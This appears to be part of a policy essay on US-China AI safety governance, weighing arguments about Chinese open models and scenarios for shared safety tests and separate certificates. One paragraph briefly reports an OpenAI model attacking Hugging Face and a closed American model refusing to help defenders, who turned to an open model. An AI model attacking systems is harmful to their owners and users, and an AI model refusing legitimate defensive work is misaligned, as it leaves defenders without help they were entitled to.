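After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that a technological lead was America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Ma reports in the Global Times that on 6 December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the American industry should not pause unless China joined a global pause. Ma presents the remark as part of an effort to exaggerate the dangers of Chinese open models. The academic Liu Wei told the newspaper that such arguments treat safety as a tool and apply zero-sum logic to a shared risk.

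American companies benefit if customers come to distrust free Chinese models, but Chinese sources support the technical part of their warning. Concordia, which DeepSeek paid, found that V4 Pro broke safety rules much more often without guardrails. DeepSeek itself has written stricter rules for publishing the weights of its strongest models. Neither has an obvious commercial reason to make Chinese open models look dangerous.

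Bessent's argument is weaker on the remedy. A better American model may help defenders, but it would not disable a Chinese model that criminals have already downloaded. Open models can also help defenders. Kristy Loke recounts in the report by Graylin and colleagues that when an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face in July, defenders used Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 after a closed American model had refused to help.

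Amodei's condition can also be read in more than one way. A company that fears losing its lead to a careless rival has a real reason to want everyone included, and Anthropic's policy relies on that argument. But while Beijing refuses to slow down, the condition also means that no American company has to. A rule that applied equally to American and Chinese open-weight models would be the best sign that safety was the main concern. Banning Chinese models but leaving equally capable American ones alone would make Liu's criticism much more convincing.

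### Matching tests with separate certificates

The two sides could also adopt similar risk lists and tests while each keeps its own standards and refuses the other's certificates. Suppose Concordia gives a DeepSeek model a score of 60 on an agreed set of hacking tasks, and an American laboratory repeats the test and gets 61. The European AI Office might still ask for a report from an evaluator it has approved, and an American developer entering China would still need to file with the CAC. Developers would pay for some of the same work twice, but outsiders could check each side's claims.

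Much of a middle outcome between convergence and competition already exists. The risk lists overlap, TC260 and the American committee INCITS are working on separate standards, and neither government has a known arrangement to accept the other's results. Practice still falls short of that outcome because the two sides lack common tests. Researchers share some benchmarks, but TC260's requirements for generative AI services still concentrate on what a model writes.

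The outcome would be fairly stable for closed models, because a regulator can keep a service off its market until the developer passes the local tests. It would give less protection from open-weight models. An American user can download a Chinese model even if American regulators reject its certificate, so a rejection would mostly affect large companies and public bodies that need one. Shared tests would be more useful for open-weight models, since they would show everyone how dangerous a model is.

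Matching tests would also help countries that don't want to choose a side. An Indonesian ministry could compare a Chinese and an American model on the same scale, even if the two were certified under different systems. If the tests differed as well, the ministry would have to decide which country's evaluators to believe, and it would probably believe those from its supplier's country.

The need to keep biological test questions secret would limit even this. Cyber tests are an easier place to start because laboratories can build artificial targets and share them fairly safely. The two sides might therefore have common cyber tests years before common biological tests.

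### What would have to happen for each outcome

| Outcome | What would have to happen | An early sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full convergence | Both sides adopt comparable thresholds, let outsiders check their evaluators and change their rules to accept foreign results | The AI Office accepts a Chinese evaluator's report as evidence under the AI Act |
| Matching tests, separate certificates | The CAC adds dangerous-capability tests to its filing process, and evaluators agree on how to run and report them | Chinese and American laboratories publish results for the same model using one method |
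| Rivalry | The dialogue lapses, and each side promotes its own tests through alliances, procurement or restrictions on foreign models | WAICO adopts an evaluation standard that its members require and Western regulators reject |

Full convergence would require the biggest commitments from China and the United States, whose governments currently trust each other least. China would need evaluators with enough independence and legal access to satisfy foreigners, and the United States would need to keep its promises through a change of administration. Chinese and European practice could converge first, because Chinese developers that sell in Europe already have to comply with the AI Act.

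The middle outcome does not require a treaty. If the CAC added cyber tests to its filing process and published the method, Western evaluators could compare that method with their own. Chinese officials could do this for domestic reasons, without presenting it as a concession to Washington.

Rivalry could develop without anyone deciding to reject common tests. The dialogue could lapse after a trade dispute while separate committees finish their own standards and companies spend money to meet them. A serious incident could speed up any of these outcomes. If both governments agreed on the cause, they would have a strong reason to test for it in the same way, but if each blamed the other's models, the incident channel might fail first.
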